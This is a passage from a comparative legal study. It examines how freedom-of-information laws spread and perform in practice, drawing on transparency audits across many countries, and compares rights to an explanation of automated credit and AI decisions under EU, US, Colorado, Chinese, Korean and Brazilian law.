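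The agreement on human oversight is less impressive than the number of systems suggests, because it comes partly from one borrowed or imposed rule. Eight of the eleven systems are EU member states or the EU itself, and data-protection law sets the same basic limit on automated decisions in all eight. The United Kingdom kept much of that law when it left the EU. The United States has no equivalent general law, and Ferrari Zumbini describes how the Biden administration recommended human review of important automated decisions before the Trump administration cut back oversight to speed up the use of AI.

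The cases were also easy in one respect, because the city, the tax authority and the website gave almost no reasons, and any legal system that values reasons should object to that. A harder test would be the general page about the program that the city supplied in the second fictional country, because the German and American contributors already expect different things of an explanation. Della Cananea acknowledges that general principles sometimes produce obligations whose content varies, and testing a page like this would show how much it varies.

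The differences are stronger evidence than the similarities because they appear even where the written law is the same. Austria and Italy share a privacy law and a right to reasons. If a company sold the same licensing program to both countries, an Italian applicant could probably have an expert search its code for errors, while an Austrian applicant would have to rely on the city's explanation. The Austrian might still do better in the end, because her court would decide the application itself rather than wait for the city to try again.

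## How freedom-of-information laws spread and how much they are used

An Italian applicant could ask for the program behind her refusal because Italian law already gave people a right to see administrative documents. Most countries now give people a broader right, under freedom-of-information laws, to request documents from public bodies. These laws are the longest test of a borrowed transparency duty, since they began in a few countries and have had decades to spread. Researchers have also sent the same requests to officials in dozens of countries, so there is evidence of how the laws work in practice as well as how they are worded.

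### From Sweden to 142 countries

Sweden passed the first freedom-of-information law in 1766, as part of an act on the freedom of the press. Finland passed the second in 1951. The United States enacted its Freedom of Information Act in 1966, which became the best-known model. Berliner (2012), in *Institutionalizing Transparency*, recounts that all 27 federal agencies and departments that testified about the American bill opposed it. President Lyndon Johnson signed it, but his aide Bill Moyers wrote that Johnson "had to be dragged kicking and screaming to the signing".

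Few countries followed at first. *Transparency & Silence* (2006), a study by the legal advocacy group Open Society Justice Initiative, counts twelve laws by 1990 and 65 by the end of 2005. Paraguay's law became the hundredth in 2014. Roberts (2014), in *Making Transparency Policies Work*, called this "cause for muted celebration" because even a well-drafted law can be useless in practice. RTI Rating's *By Country* table, which scores the text of each law, now covers 142 countries, including Cuba, whose law dates from 2026.

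The newer laws typically let anyone ask for information without giving a reason, require officials to answer within a fixed time, and allow them to withhold only what falls under listed exceptions. Hungary's 1992 law, the first in a formerly communist country, gave officials fifteen days to answer and created a commissioner to oversee the system. Other countries in Eastern Europe used it as a model. Advocacy groups also helped spread the pattern. The Justice Initiative published ten principles for legislators, and the London-based organisation Article 19 wrote legal analyses of draft laws.

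The texts of the laws still differ in ways that matter to requesters. Estonian officials had five days to answer a request, while South African officials had thirty and could extend that by another thirty. Older laws, such as the French one, gave access to official documents, while most newer ones cover any information the government holds.

A government can also borrow the name of a freedom-of-information law for a different purpose. Zimbabwe passed an Access to Information and Privacy Act in 2002, but Berliner reports that in practice it gave the government more power to control the media and harass journalists. The National Security Archive, an American research group, described the laws of Zimbabwe and Uzbekistan as freedom-of-information laws in name only, so a count by title would wrongly record both as successful borrowings.

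### Why governments bound themselves

Ackerman and Sandoval-Ballesteros (2006) argued in *The Global Explosion of Freedom of Information Laws* that government leaders generally do not favour such laws, which expose them to criticism and bring them no immediate benefit. On this view, campaigners and international bodies had to force the laws through. Tony Blair, whose government passed the British act in 2000, later called himself a "naive, foolish, irresponsible nincompoop" in his memoirs for having done so.

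Berliner thought this left too much unexplained, since campaigns succeeded in some countries and failed for decades in others. He suggested that a ruling party can benefit from a freedom-of-information law when it fears losing the next election, because the law would let it keep getting information after it leaves office and use it to watch its successors. The law also makes a promise of openness more believable to voters, since a later government would find it harder to repeal a law than to drop a promise.

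He tested the idea with a model that estimates how much each feature of a country changes its chance of passing a law in a given year, if it has not already passed one. For an otherwise average country in 2008, the estimated chance was 5% if the party in power had not changed in the previous five years, 8% after one change, 14% after two and 23% after three. The chance also roughly doubled, to 11%, if the largest opposition party's vote share was twenty percentage points above its recent average.

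Other countries' laws also influenced adoption. When about 60% of a country's partners in international organisations had a law, its chance of adopting one was 22%, compared with 6% when about 40% did. Having neighbours with laws also made adoption more likely.

Individual countries fit the insurance theory to varying degrees. In South Korea, the president elected in 1992 had promised a law, but parliament passed one only in December 1996, after his party had lost its majority and a year before it lost the presidency. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party lost the presidency in 2000 after 71 years in power. Two years later, it supported a stronger draft of the information law than the new ruling party did at first. Nigeria is a weaker example than Berliner suggests. Its parliament revived a long-stalled bill as an unusually fair election approached in 2011, but the president signed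 it after winning more than 58% of the vote, when he had less need of insurance.

Better evidence comes from Mexico, whose states share a national history and constitution. *Competing for transparency* compares the 31 states and the Federal District and finds that the more politically competitive ones passed their own information laws faster, even after accounting for the party in power, corruption and civil society.

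The influence of foreign money on whether countries adopt these laws is harder to assess. The Associated Press, an American news agency that tested the laws in 2011, reported that dozens of countries had passed them to meet conditions for agreements or donor funding (Lincoln Daily News, 2011). It also reported that such laws work less well than those passed under public pressure. Berliner found that neither dependence on aid nor the use of International Monetary Fund credit had a clear effect on whether a country adopted a law. Both claims can be true because he measured how much aid a country received, not whether a donor had asked for such a law.

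But the agency's claim that money produces weak laws does not hold everywhere. Wanting to join the European Union pushed the governments of Bulgaria and Romania towards openness, and both countries then did better than France and Spain in the Justice Initiative's tests. Outside pressure probably does less harm when local groups want the same law and are ready to use it.

The spread of these laws clearly supports the convergence position as far as their text is concerned. Countries with no tradition of open government adopted them, often using the same few models. The reasons for adoption support the position less. If the insurance theory is right, a party passes the law because of its own electoral prospects, which can change.

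### High scores and unanswered requests

The Centre for Law and Democracy, a Canadian non-profit, scores each law out of 150 points in its RTI Rating. It uses 61 indicators, such as how many public bodies the law covers, how narrow its exceptions are and whether requesters can appeal. Afghanistan comes first, with 139 points. Sweden has 101, the United States 82, France 66 and Germany 55. Nine of the ten highest-rated countries first passed their laws in 2000 or later.

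Older laws score badly partly because drafters of newer laws have learned from them. *Domestic and International Access to Information Initiatives* (2026), a briefing by the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, attributes Canada's middling rank to lax deadlines, broad exceptions and the lack of a rule that lets the public interest override those exceptions. It calls the rating useful for assessing legislation but adds that access also depends on practice and politics. Ratings and actual access can differ widely. Afghanistan's law still tops the list, although the Taliban have governed the country since 2021.

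The Justice Initiative's study remains the most careful attempt to measure what happens in practice. In 2004, its partners filed 1,926 requests in fourteen countries. In each country, seven people submitted 70 questions to 18 public institutions, and each question was asked twice, by different people, some weeks apart. The requesters included journalists, business people and members of excluded groups, such as people who could not read. They asked for information that officials ought to hold and could normally release, such as how much a district had spent on its roads.

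Seven of the countries had a dedicated freedom-of-information law, and requesters there received information 33% of the time, against 12% in the other seven. The most common result overall was no answer, which was the outcome for 38% of requests in the countries with a law and 56% in those without one. The laws may not have caused these differences, because countries that pass them may already have more open officials.

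The table compares the seven countries that had a law. A response counted as compliant if officials gave the information, or if they properly refused, referred the request elsewhere or explained that they did not hold the information. The scores are based on the laws as RTI Rating lists them now, so some laws may have changed since the test.

| Country | Law passed | Score for the text (of 150) | Compliant responses, 2004 | No response, 2004 |
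|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2000 | 92 | 63% | 24% |
| Romania | 2001 | 85 | 60% | 31% |
| Armenia | 2003 | 102 | 54% | 36% |
| Mexico | 2002 | 136 | 38% | 21% |
| France | 1978 | 66 | 31% | 51% |
| Peru | 2002 | 93 | 30% | 39% |
| South Africa | 2000 | 118 | 19% | 62% |

The country with the highest-rated law came fourth, and the country with the second-highest came last. France did badly although its law was 25 years old. The Justice Initiative did not conclude that the French government was more secretive overall. French authorities already publish a lot of information in reports and on websites, including some that the requesters wanted.

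The study also found that, even within one country, access to information depended on who asked. People who said they worked for non-governmental organisations received information 32% of the time, compared with 11% for people from excluded groups. When two people asked the same institution the same question, they got different results in 57% of cases. In Armenia, a district office told one requester that it had no figure for its road repairs but gave the figure to a journalist.

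Later audits covered more countries but asked fewer questions:

- **Terrorism records, 2011.** The Associated Press asked 105 countries and the European Union about arrests and convictions for terrorism. According to *Half of FOI Laws Not Working, AP Concludes* (2011), 14 countries answered in full within their legal deadline and 38 eventually answered most of the questions. Another 54 had given no answers when the agency published its results, and 35 of those had never acknowledged the request.
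- **Public spending, 2011.** Campaigners sent six questions about spending on the environment, maternal health and foreign aid to each of 80 countries. Scoop's *Right to Information* (2011), which carries their announcement, gives 480 requests in all. One in four produced full information and 38% met silence.
- **The same two requests, 2025.** The Centre for Law and Democracy found volunteers in 122 countries, but got results from only 76. Mendel and Vagliano (2025), in *Global Comparative Testing of Responses to Requests for Information*, report that 38% of the 146 requests got no substantive reply, and 42% produced full disclosure.

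The non-response rate was 38% in all three periods, which is partly a coincidence because the audits asked about different things and the 2011 spending audit included countries without a law. Still, nothing here suggests that officials have become much better at replying. The terrorism audit was also a harsh test because it asked every country about one sensitive subject. Six countries refused on national security grounds, which might have been lawful.

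Some countries did well in the spending audit without a strong freedom-of-information law, so the law should not get too much credit for the results. Namibia came fourth eleven years before it had a law, according to RTI Rating's dates, and Costa Rica came fourteenth six years before it had one. Germany, whose law is among the lowest rated, came fifteenth.

### Why good drafting did not predict good practice

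Berliner examined the same puzzle with scores from Global Integrity, an organisation that asked local researchers and journalists how well access to information worked in their country. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 49 countries with a law averaged about 54 and the 41 without one averaged about 25. But among the countries with a law, those with stronger texts did not have better practice. Serbia had the strongest text but did worse in practice than Lithuania, which had the weakest. South Korea had the best practice and Angola the worst, although their texts were about equally strong.

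The countries that passed laws most recently had better examples to draw on and more experienced advisers, but they were also poorer and less democratic on average. That alone would make strong texts appear alongside weak practice, even if careful drafting does no harm. When Berliner accounted for wealth, democracy and a few other features, the negative link between the two became weaker in most versions of the statistical model, though it did not turn positive in any.

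Characteristics of the country itself predicted good practice. Moving from a fairly poor country to a fairly rich one, with the other features held constant, added about 24 points to the practice score. The equivalent move from a less democratic country to a more democratic one added about 12 points, and having more international non-governmental organisations added nearly 23. Local organisations working on freedom of information added up to about 33 points in poorer countries but made no clear difference in rich ones.

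These estimates are based on fewer than fifty countries, and the scores come from local experts whose standards may vary. The organisations may also prefer to work where officials already respond, so the direction of causation is uncertain. Separate data support the gap between text and practice. Council on Foreign Relations' *Legal rights books and practice* finds a negative correlation between the ratings and the World Justice Project's 2014 measure of open government, which came from surveys in 99 countries.

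Bulgaria gives some idea of how organisations could make up for a weak law. Its appeal system is one of the weakest in the rating, with 3 points against 29 for Serbia and India. The Access to Information Programme, a Bulgarian organisation active since 1996, trained 200 to 300 civil servants a year and took refusals to court. The act gave no remedy when officials did not reply, so the organisation supported a case in which the Supreme Administrative Court accepted that people could challenge such silence. In 2003, the court held that an official who did not reply had broken the law.

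### India

Indian campaigners did not get a working national freedom-of-information law until 2005. V. P. Singh had promised one in the 1989 election campaign, and parliament passed one in 2002 that never took effect. The present Right to Information Act followed a change of government, and hundreds of thousands of people now use it every year.

Many requesters want a service more than a document. ARTICLE 19's *Right to Know Day 2009* (2009) describes Indians filing requests to make the police act or to obtain social security payments. Asking an office why a file has not moved puts the responsible official on record, which may be enough to get it moving.

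Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto tested whether requests under India's Right to Information Act helped people from Delhi's slums get ration cards, which entitle poor households to cheap food. They assigned applicants to four groups: one simply applied, one added a letter of support from a local organisation, one paid a bribe, and one followed up with a request under the Act asking what had happened to the application. The information request worked almost as well as the bribe, while the letter hardly helped. The experiment was small and covered one service in one city, but it is rare evidence that a transparency right changed what happened to individual poor people.

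More than 400,000 appeals and complaints were pending before India's information commissions in mid-2024, according to the citizens' group Satark Nagrik Sangathan. An official who refuses a request can therefore expect a long wait before anyone overrules the decision, and sometimes the requester will have given up by then.

In 2019, parliament also amended the Act to let the central government set information commissioners' pay and terms, which the Act itself had fixed. A 2023 data-protection law widened the exception for personal information by removing that clause's public-interest test, though a more general public-interest rule elsewhere in the Act remains. Officials could use the wider exception to withhold the names of people responsible for a decision, which would weaken the kind of request that helped the ration-card applicants.

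### China

China adopted regulations on open government information in 2007, and they took effect in May 2008. According to the Associated Press, China had promised a system for requesting public records when it joined the World Trade Organization. The law professor Weibing Xiao estimated that the government received about 100,000 requests in 2010. Offices varied from releasing nothing to releasing everything. The number of requests is modest for China's population, but it shows that people thought the rules were worth trying.

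The 2008 text let people request information that served special needs in their work, daily life or research. This gave officials an easy ground for refusal that most other laws exclude by not requiring requesters to give a reason. The 2019 revision removed the condition but gave officials firmer grounds for refusal by adding exceptions for internal management and for documents from the decision-making process. It also let authorities question people who file an unreasonable number of requests.

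Citizens have sued over refusals, with mixed success. In 2015, a Nantong court dismissed Lu Hongxia's case as an abuse of the right to information, after her family had filed more than ninety requests. In *Freedom of Information Laws on the Global Stage* (2018), the legal scholar Clement Yongxi Chen describes Chinese officials as relying on exemptions that are not in the law and examines how courts deal with them. This seems to fit Teubner's account, since the right keeps its foreign form but acquires local limits.

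Even a successful request may change nothing. The Associated Press reported on Zhao Fengping, a professor in Zhengzhou whose mother was about to lose her home to a building project. Zhao used China's disclosure regulations to get the project's records, which showed that the approval had effectively expired and that its address was the corner of two streets that do not meet. Officials told her that this was not their problem, and the wrecking crews came anyway. The written law gave her a right to records similar to that of a requester in Stockholm, but no authority would act on what she found.

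### Mexico

Foreign advocates admired Mexico's system most. Its 2002 federal law treated an unanswered request as approved in principle. A requester who heard nothing within twenty working days could go to the Federal Institute for Access to Information, which would make the agency release the information unless an exception applied. The agency then had to pay the copying costs, and the officials responsible might face penalties. The Institute had a budget of about $22 million a year.

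In the Justice Initiative's test, Mexico's federal bodies left 11% of requests unanswered, while the government of Mexico City, which had a separate law, left 56% unanswered. The requests were made in the same country and year, so general poverty or legal tradition cannot explain much of the gap.

For *Dynamic Transparency* (2017), Lagunes and Pocasangre sent 307 requests to Mexican government bodies in 2007, 2013 and 2015 in the name of an ordinary man. By 2015 officials were replying more often and giving more information, but they took longer. In 2007, the researchers also sent requests from a man who hinted at influential connections, and officials mostly did not favour him. This was a better result than the unequal treatment the Justice Initiative found elsewhere.

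Congress abolished the regulator anyway. A constitutional reform in late 2024 ended its independence, and in March 2025 its powers passed to a ministry, so the executive now supervises information requests made to itself. The government said this would save money and remove duplicated work. Under the insurance theory, another possible reason is that the ruling party, Morena, had little cause to fear being out of office soon and needing the information itself. By then it held the presidency and, with two smaller allied parties, had enough votes in Congress to change the constitution.

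Mexico still ranks second on the RTI Rating, with 26 points for its appeal system. In the early 2020s, two decades of evidence could have led someone designing an AI transparency regulator to copy Mexico's, which was about to disappear.

### Whether borrowing is to blame

The countries that developed freedom-of-information laws first often do not do clearly better than those that borrowed them, which suggests that foreign origin is not what makes borrowed law work badly. No Right Turn's *Testing freedom of information worldwide* (2011), a New Zealand blogger's account of the terrorism audit, notes that Guatemala sent all the documents in ten days and Turkey in seven. Canada asked for 200 more days. The American Federal Bureau of Investigation answered six months late, with a sheet that contained only four dates, two words and a large blank area.

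One request to one agency proves little, but a study by Wagner in the *Journal of Civic Information* found that American agencies' disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act declined between 1975 and 2018. Cicatiello, Gaeta and Pasquier found in 2023 that many municipalities in Belgium, a rich democracy, did not comply with freedom-of-information law, often because they lacked resources or were unfamiliar with it.

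Berliner's estimates show that poverty explains part of the pattern, but India came third in the spending audit and Armenia fifth. The 2004 interviews with officials suggest more ordinary causes. A South African official admitted ignoring requests because she did not know the law and was afraid to respond. A Chilean minister was relieved that requests would not come often, because the ministry had no idea what to do with them. These remarks describe offices that had received hardly any requests before, and they have little to do with where the law came from.

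This supports the view that results depend on local demand. It fits less well with the idea that a country's nineteenth-century history determines those results, since the transplant-effect study classed both India and Mexico as unreceptive. But none of the audits recorded how carefully each country had adapted its law, so they cannot show whether adaptation helps. Late adopters were also poorer, more recently democratic and more exposed to foreign advice. Separating these causes would require comparing similar countries that borrowed in different ways.

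Enforcement also matters, although a separate body does not always help. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025), a note on research into the German states, reports that states with an ombudsman inside government responded to requests less often. The project suspects that such offices tend to side with the agencies and usually cannot enforce anything. The Mexican institute, by contrast, could order disclosure. Knowing that a country has a regulator is therefore of little use without knowing what the regulator can do and who can dismiss it.

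### What carries over to AI duties on companies

Experience with freedom-of-information laws is most useful for explanation duties, because a rejected borrower usually has to ask for the explanation and then wait, like someone requesting a file. Such a duty is most likely to fail because the company doesn't reply. A legislature could decide in advance the legal effect of a missed deadline, as Mexico did. It could, for instance, let a regulator order the explanation as soon as the deadline passes. Companies may also give better answers to journalists and lawyers than to ordinary customers, so a regulator that looks only at the quality of published examples could miss most of the problem.

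The audit method would also work for AI transparency duties. Researchers could choose lenders in many countries and have two people ask each one the same question about a refused loan. The results would be better evidence of whether countries agree in practice than a comparison of statutes, a high score for an AI law's text, or a close match with the EU's AI Act.

The reasons for adopting the laws transfer less well. Politicians who pass a freedom-of-information law restrict themselves, while a transparency duty on lenders or AI developers restricts somebody else. Parliaments should therefore find such a duty easier to pass, and a government may be more willing to fine a company than to discipline its own ministry. But companies can lobby or withdraw products from a small market in ways that ministries cannot. Fear of losing an election would have little effect on whether these duties are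 passed, enforced or resisted.

The audits also provide little evidence about documentation and labelling. A freedom-of-information law mostly opens records that already exist, and the Justice Initiative did not count it as a breach when an office had never collected the information. A developer that must write technical documentation has to produce something new. If it must publish that document without being asked, there is no request to leave unanswered, and the likely failure is a vague or incomplete page.

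Companies can also offer different excuses from governments. Governments in the audits cited national security, while the credit scorer in CK's case cited trade secrets. Most freedom-of-information laws hardly apply to private business. In a 2017 article quoted in barnoldlaw's *FOI* (2017), the American scholar David Pozen complains that the American act directs scrutiny at domestic agencies while "insulating" corporations from it.

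South Africa is an exception, because its constitution gives people access to information held by private persons when they need it to exercise or protect a right. That is close to the access a borrower would want to a lender's scoring system. But the Justice Initiative sent its South African requests to public institutions and state-linked companies, so the 62% that went unanswered is not evidence of how private banks respond. Private banks' responses to people who invoked the constitutional right would be more relevant to AI duties than anything ministries have done.

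## Rights to an explanation of an AI decision

A city owes a licence applicant reasons for its decision, but in most countries a private company such as a bank, employer or insurer can turn someone down without explanation unless a statute requires one. The EU, China, South Korea and Brazil put this requirement in their data-protection laws, while the United States put it in its consumer-credit laws in the 1970s. Newer AI laws are adding to these requirements.

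### "The logic involved"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" that CK invoked against the Austrian credit scorer.

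The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the preamble, which is not binding. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* recounts the dispute that followed. Some scholars, including Selbst and Powles, thought the two articles together created a right to an explanation. Others, including Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, thought companies had to give only general information about how a system worked.

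Companies could also avoid the duty by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. In a German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, "OQ", after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and argued that its clients made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score either, because it had never received the details.

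The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judgment is less clear about lenders whose staff weigh the score against other evidence, because the CJEU did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law permitted such scoring.

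CK's dispute with the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet Austria settled what the information must contain. A phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract as a credit risk, yet the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her suggested very good credit. The scorer also told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more.

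A second Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough explanation. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from this duty. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information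 to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

A statement that a higher income would have changed the result is easier to use than a formula but harder to check. CK would have to rely on the regulator or the court to verify that the company told the truth.

### Article 86 and its limits

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act contained no rights for individuals, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out. Negotiators later added the right to an explanation in Article 86. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. This matters in hiring, where a manager usually approves a program's ranking.

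The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the Act's high-risk uses, which include life and health insurance but not car insurance. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national laws can create exceptions, and the article does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

Under a 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a human review. Article 86 of the AI Act may therefore matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

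Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a company and a job applicant could disagree about whether it already applies.

No court has settled the meaning of Article 86 of the EU AI Act. In a Bulgarian case, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that Article 86 entitled him to know how the company's software had calculated them. The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions to the CJEU, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither this case nor a second one on Article 86 could yet succeed under that article.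 Calculating phone bills also does not appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The American letter of refusal

American credit law applies the same explanation rules whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

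If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score, the main factors that lowered it and the name of the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The Act also applies to insurers and employers, but only if they relied on such a report, so an insurer that scores customers using only its own data owes no notice under it.

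Neither law has a trade-secret exception for the reasons. Lenders have less need for one, because a list of reasons reveals little about the model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, warned that lenders couldn't use a model so complex that they were unable to identify the reasons. In 2025 the CJEU reached a similar position based on a very different text. Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, but most federal courts do not let individuals sue over missing notices under the credit-reporting law.

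### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the xAI case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

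The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about credit, hiring, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so having a human sign off on the decision doesn't exempt it. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must give the person a description of the decision and the system's role in it, and explain how to get more information, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. It has to offer that review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". It can withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it is doing so.

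Colorado's 2024 law required companies to disclose the principal reasons for a decision, but the 2026 statute does not. The attorney general's draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore this requirement. Companies would also have to disclose any score they relied on and any inference they drew, such as a guess about an applicant's social class from their address and past jobs. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) warns that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply the reasons. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

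In *Patchwork vs Framework*, Bowen and Lölfing see Colorado's retreat from its first law as evidence that American and European AI regulation are moving apart. That is a fair reading of the risk-management rules, which the state dropped, but the draft's rules on explanations would bring Colorado closer to the EU than federal law is.

### China, South Korea and Brazil

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Under Article 24, a person can require an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. An early draft let people decide whether the effect was major, much as Article 86 of the EU AI Act does, but the final text leaves this to officials and courts. Article 24 does not define an adequate explanation or mention trade secrets. The internet regulator, the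 Cyberspace Administration of China, leads enforcement, and fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. If a company rejects a request, the person can sue.

Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, including the main types of data used and how they affected the result. A credit law gives borrowers a similar right over automated credit scoring. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds the principle that affected people should be able to receive a "clear and meaningful" explanation of an AI system's main criteria, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. It also requires developers and providers of high-impact AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, to plan how they will explain the AI's results.

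Brazil's General Data Protection Law is closely modelled on the GDPR. Article 20 lets people request a review of a solely automated decision, including one about their credit profile, and obtain clear information on the criteria and procedures behind it. The company may withhold business secrets, but the data-protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination. The law lacks the GDPR's right to a human reviewer because in 2019 the president vetoed a clause requiring one. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation and to human review, again with an exception for business secrets.

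The table compares the laws that give a person a claim to an explanation or a notice.

| Law | When it applies | What the person gets | Trade secrets | Main enforcer | Can the person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Solely automated decisions, including scores that lenders rely on heavily | On request, the procedure and principles applied to their data | A regulator or court weighs them | Data-protection authorities | Yes, including for compensation |
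| EU, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No rule of its own, but other laws can create exceptions | Market surveillance authorities | The Act creates no specific claim |
| US, federal credit law | Any refusal of credit | The principal reasons, plus the score if the lender used one from a credit report | No exception | Federal regulators | Yes, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
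| Colorado, from 2027 | Decisions that a system materially influenced | A description of the decision and the system's role; under the draft rules, also the reasons and any score | The company can withhold them but must say so | Attorney general only | No new right to sue |
| China, Article 24 | Automated decisions with a major effect | On request, an explanation of undefined content | Not mentioned | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, if the company rejects the request |
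| South Korea, data law | Fully automated decisions | On request, the result, the main data and their effect | The company can refuse for a legitimate reason | Personal Information Protection Commission | Yes, for damages |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions | On request, the criteria and procedures, and a review | The company can withhold them, but may face an audit | National data-protection authority | Yes |

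### One refused loan in three places

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. A credit bureau's model gives her a low score, mainly because she has just moved and recently applied for three credit cards. The lender's software refuses everyone below a fixed score.

In the EU, a rejected loan applicant learns that the lender refused her after an automated assessment and that she can ask for a human review. If she requests an explanation from the credit bureau, it normally has a month to reply. She should receive her data, her score and a short account of how the bureau used them. The bureau might tell her that she would have scored above the lender's limit without her three card applications. She won't get the scoring formula. If the bureau claims trade secrecy, she can complain to the regulator or sue.

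In the United States, an applicant who is denied credit receives a letter within 30 days. It states her credit score, names the credit bureau, and either gives the reasons for the denial, such as "number of recent inquiries" and "length of residence", or explains how to request them. She isn't told how much each factor lowered her score, and federal law gives her no right to a human review. In Colorado, from January, she could also learn what part software played in the decision and ask for a person to reconsider it.

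In China, she may see only an app message saying her application did not pass a general assessment. She can ask the lender to explain, and it must respond, but it could plausibly send anything from a list of factors to a paragraph about its risk controls. She can also get her record from the central bank's credit-reporting centre, free twice a year, and challenge errors in it. If she refuses the automated decision, a person should then review her case, although the law doesn't require that person to lend to her.

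The European applicant has the strongest rights, but the American applicant is the most likely to receive reasons, because the lender must write to her without being asked. In the audits of freedom-of-information laws, more than a third of requests went unanswered. Where an EU right depends on a request, a credit bureau could easily leave that request unanswered too.

### Whether shared words have shared content

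The GDPR is a good test of whether countries that share a legal text interpret it the same way. Before the CJEU intervened, national authorities handled very similar complaints from CK and OQ differently. The Austrian regulator ordered more disclosure to CK, while the regulator in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, partly relying on German rules about scoring. The GDPR's language versions also differ. The CJEU noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions of "meaningful information" emphasise its usefulness and the Spanish and Polish versions its importance, while the English and German versions also suggest that it must be easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

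Interpretations of the right to an explanation converged within the EU only because a single court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), could impose one. That took until 2025, nine years after the EU adopted the text. Courts in Brazil, China and the UK do not have to follow the CJEU's interpretation. The UK Parliament has since rewritten its version of the rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows companies to make more of these decisions.

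Brazil provides some support for Teubner. In 2014, before the country had a general data law, its Superior Court of Justice held that consumers could ask which personal information had gone into a credit score and where it came from, but that the scoring method was a business secret. Judges could follow this ruling when they apply Article 20 of the later data law to a refused loan. If they do, the borrower will learn which data the bureau used but not how they affected the score, even though Article 20 is worded much like the GDPR.

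South Korea and the EU both now use the phrase "clear and meaningful" for explanations of AI decisions, but they treat a system's complexity differently. The Korean principle requires an explanation only as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The CJEU rejected complexity as an excuse under the GDPR, and will probably be inclined to read Article 86 of the EU AI Act the same way. A Korean company with an opaque model could therefore explain less than a European one and still meet the "clear and meaningful" standard.

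*The Principle of Transparency in AI Regulation* (Kharitonova and Lendvai, 2025) finds that China's AI rules tie explainability to moral principles approved by the state. Article 24 makes no such link, so this finding is weak evidence about explanations for refused loans. Published judgments that define an adequate explanation for a borrower would be far better evidence.

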